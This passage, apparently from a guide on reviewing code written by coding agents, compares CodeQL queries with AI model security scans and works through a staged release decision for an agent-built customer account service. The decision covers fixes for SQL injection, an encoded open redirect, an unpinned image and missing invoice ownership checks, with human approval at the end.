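Human reviewers also make mistakes. The two people who labelled the 50 C and C++ alerts for Xiong and Zhang disagreed about 7 of them. Even so, companies that build AI scanners rely on people to check the findings. A researcher checks every report from the AI audits by GitHub's security team (Zorz, 2026, *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*). In a pilot with Microsoft, GitHub reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports.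 They need fixes*).

### Why queries are still worth running

Even if a coding agent finds several times as many known flaws as CodeQL, the queries are still worth keeping, partly because a thorough model review of every change would soon become expensive.

Queries are also repeatable, so they can block a merge without treating identical changes differently. If CodeQL raises an alert before a repair and none afterwards, the change in the code explains the difference, provided that the queries and extraction settings stayed the same. With a model, the alert might have disappeared because the second run examined the code differently. OpenAI's *Run a deep security scan* describes a slower scan for users who want less variation between runs, but does not claim to eliminate it.

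The third reason is that a query leaves a record. A team can keep the commit, the CodeQL version, the list of queries and the list of extracted files, so anyone can later repeat the scan or check whether a particular query was in the suite. The log of a model review shows which files the model opened, but not every type of flaw it considered in each one.

LeMagIT's *Chasse aux vulnérabilités* (2026) reports that GitHub's AI scans should complement CodeQL, not replace it or repeat its work. A flaw that a model, a test or a person finds can also be the basis for a new query.

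### A worked release decision

Suppose a coding agent has written a customer account service for the shop. It contains 42 Python files, a Dockerfile and a shell script, and customers use it to log in, search for products and view invoices. The team has agreed on this order of checks, with the cheaper automatic ones before those that need more time:

| Check | Evidence to keep | What stops the release |
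|---|---|---|
| 1. Permissions table | The table, approved by the shop's owner | A page or type of user is missing |
| 2. Ordinary tests | Results for the exact commit | Any test fails |
| 3. CodeQL, extended suite and the shop's own queries | Commit, CodeQL version, query list, file counts and alerts | A file is missing, the analysis fails, a high or critical alert is open, or nobody has explained a lower one |
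| 4. Libraries and passwords | List of libraries and results of both checks | A library has a serious known vulnerability, or the code contains a working password or key |
| 5. Model review, including AI Scan | Model, instructions, files opened, and a person's answer to each finding | The review didn't finish, or a finding has no answer |
| 6. Attack tests | Requests and responses from a copy with production settings | A forbidden request succeeds, or a permitted one fails |
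| 7. Human review | Reviewer's name, the commit and notes on each rule | The reviewer can't show where the code enforces a rule |

The first commit passes its ordinary tests, and CodeQL extracts all 42 Python files. It then raises an alert for SQL injection on the search page. The release stops before anyone spends money on the later checks.

In the second commit, the agent has switched to a parameterised command. CodeQL and the checks for libraries and passwords find nothing. AI Scan examines the Dockerfile and shell script and reports that the Dockerfile uses a third-party image without a fixed version. GitHub would allow the merge, but the team's own rule requires a response to the finding, and the reviewer decides it is correct. A separate model review of the Python code reports the login page's redirect. The team tries a link with `/%252Fevil.com`, which Flask decodes once before the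 check, and the browser ends up on the wrong site. Ben can also open Ana's invoice. Any one of these three problems is enough to stop the release.

The agent fixes the Dockerfile, decodes the address before checking it, and adds `require_owner` to the invoice page. The third commit passes CodeQL and the model review. Ben now gets a 403, but so do the accounts staff, who need to see every invoice. The attack tests fail again, this time because the program rejects a permitted request.

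In the fourth commit, the ownership check accepts either the invoice's owner or a member of the accounts staff. All the automatic checks pass. The human reviewer finds the code behind each rule in the permissions table, confirms that the service has no unlisted pages, and approves that commit. If the agent changes a line before the release, the approval no longer applies and the team runs the checks on the new commit. Otherwise, the team releases the approved commit and adds the ownership query to its CodeQL checks.
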